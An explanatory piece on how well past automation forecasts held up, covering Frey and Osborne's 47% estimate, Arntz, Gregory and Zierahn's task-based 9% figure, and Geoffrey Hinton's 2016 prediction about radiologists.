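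Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could technically do over "perhaps a decade or two". They didn't try to predict how many people would lose their jobs, but many people took the estimate as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The number of people on American payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to over 155 million in 2025, which disproves that popular version. The original estimate is difficult to disprove at all, and its two decades don't end until 2033.

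The ranking is easier to check. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, and there are now far fewer of them. They gave accountants and auditors 94%, yet the United States employs more of them than it did in 2013. They gave software developers about 4% and writers just under 4% because those jobs require originality, but these were among the first occupations that language models affected. Frey and Osborne's model was trained on experts' opinions about the machines of 2013, and those experts expected creative work to be the hardest to automate.

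Frey and Osborne also treated each occupation as a single unit. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at what individual workers said they did at work, and found that only about 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Many bookkeepers also deal with customers or train colleagues, which lowers their risk. Both teams relied on the same experts' judgements about what machines could do, so the gap between this 9% and Frey and Osborne's 47% comes almost entirely from how they described jobs.

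In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years ended last month, and AI now matches or beats radiologists at finding some diseases in some kinds of scan. American regulators have approved hundreds of such tools. But hospitals are short of radiologists, and in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places. An ageing population needs more scans, and a tool that detects one disease doesn't replace a radiologist, who looks for everything. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and take legal responsibility for the report.

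Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A medical student who took his advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career in a field that is still short of people.
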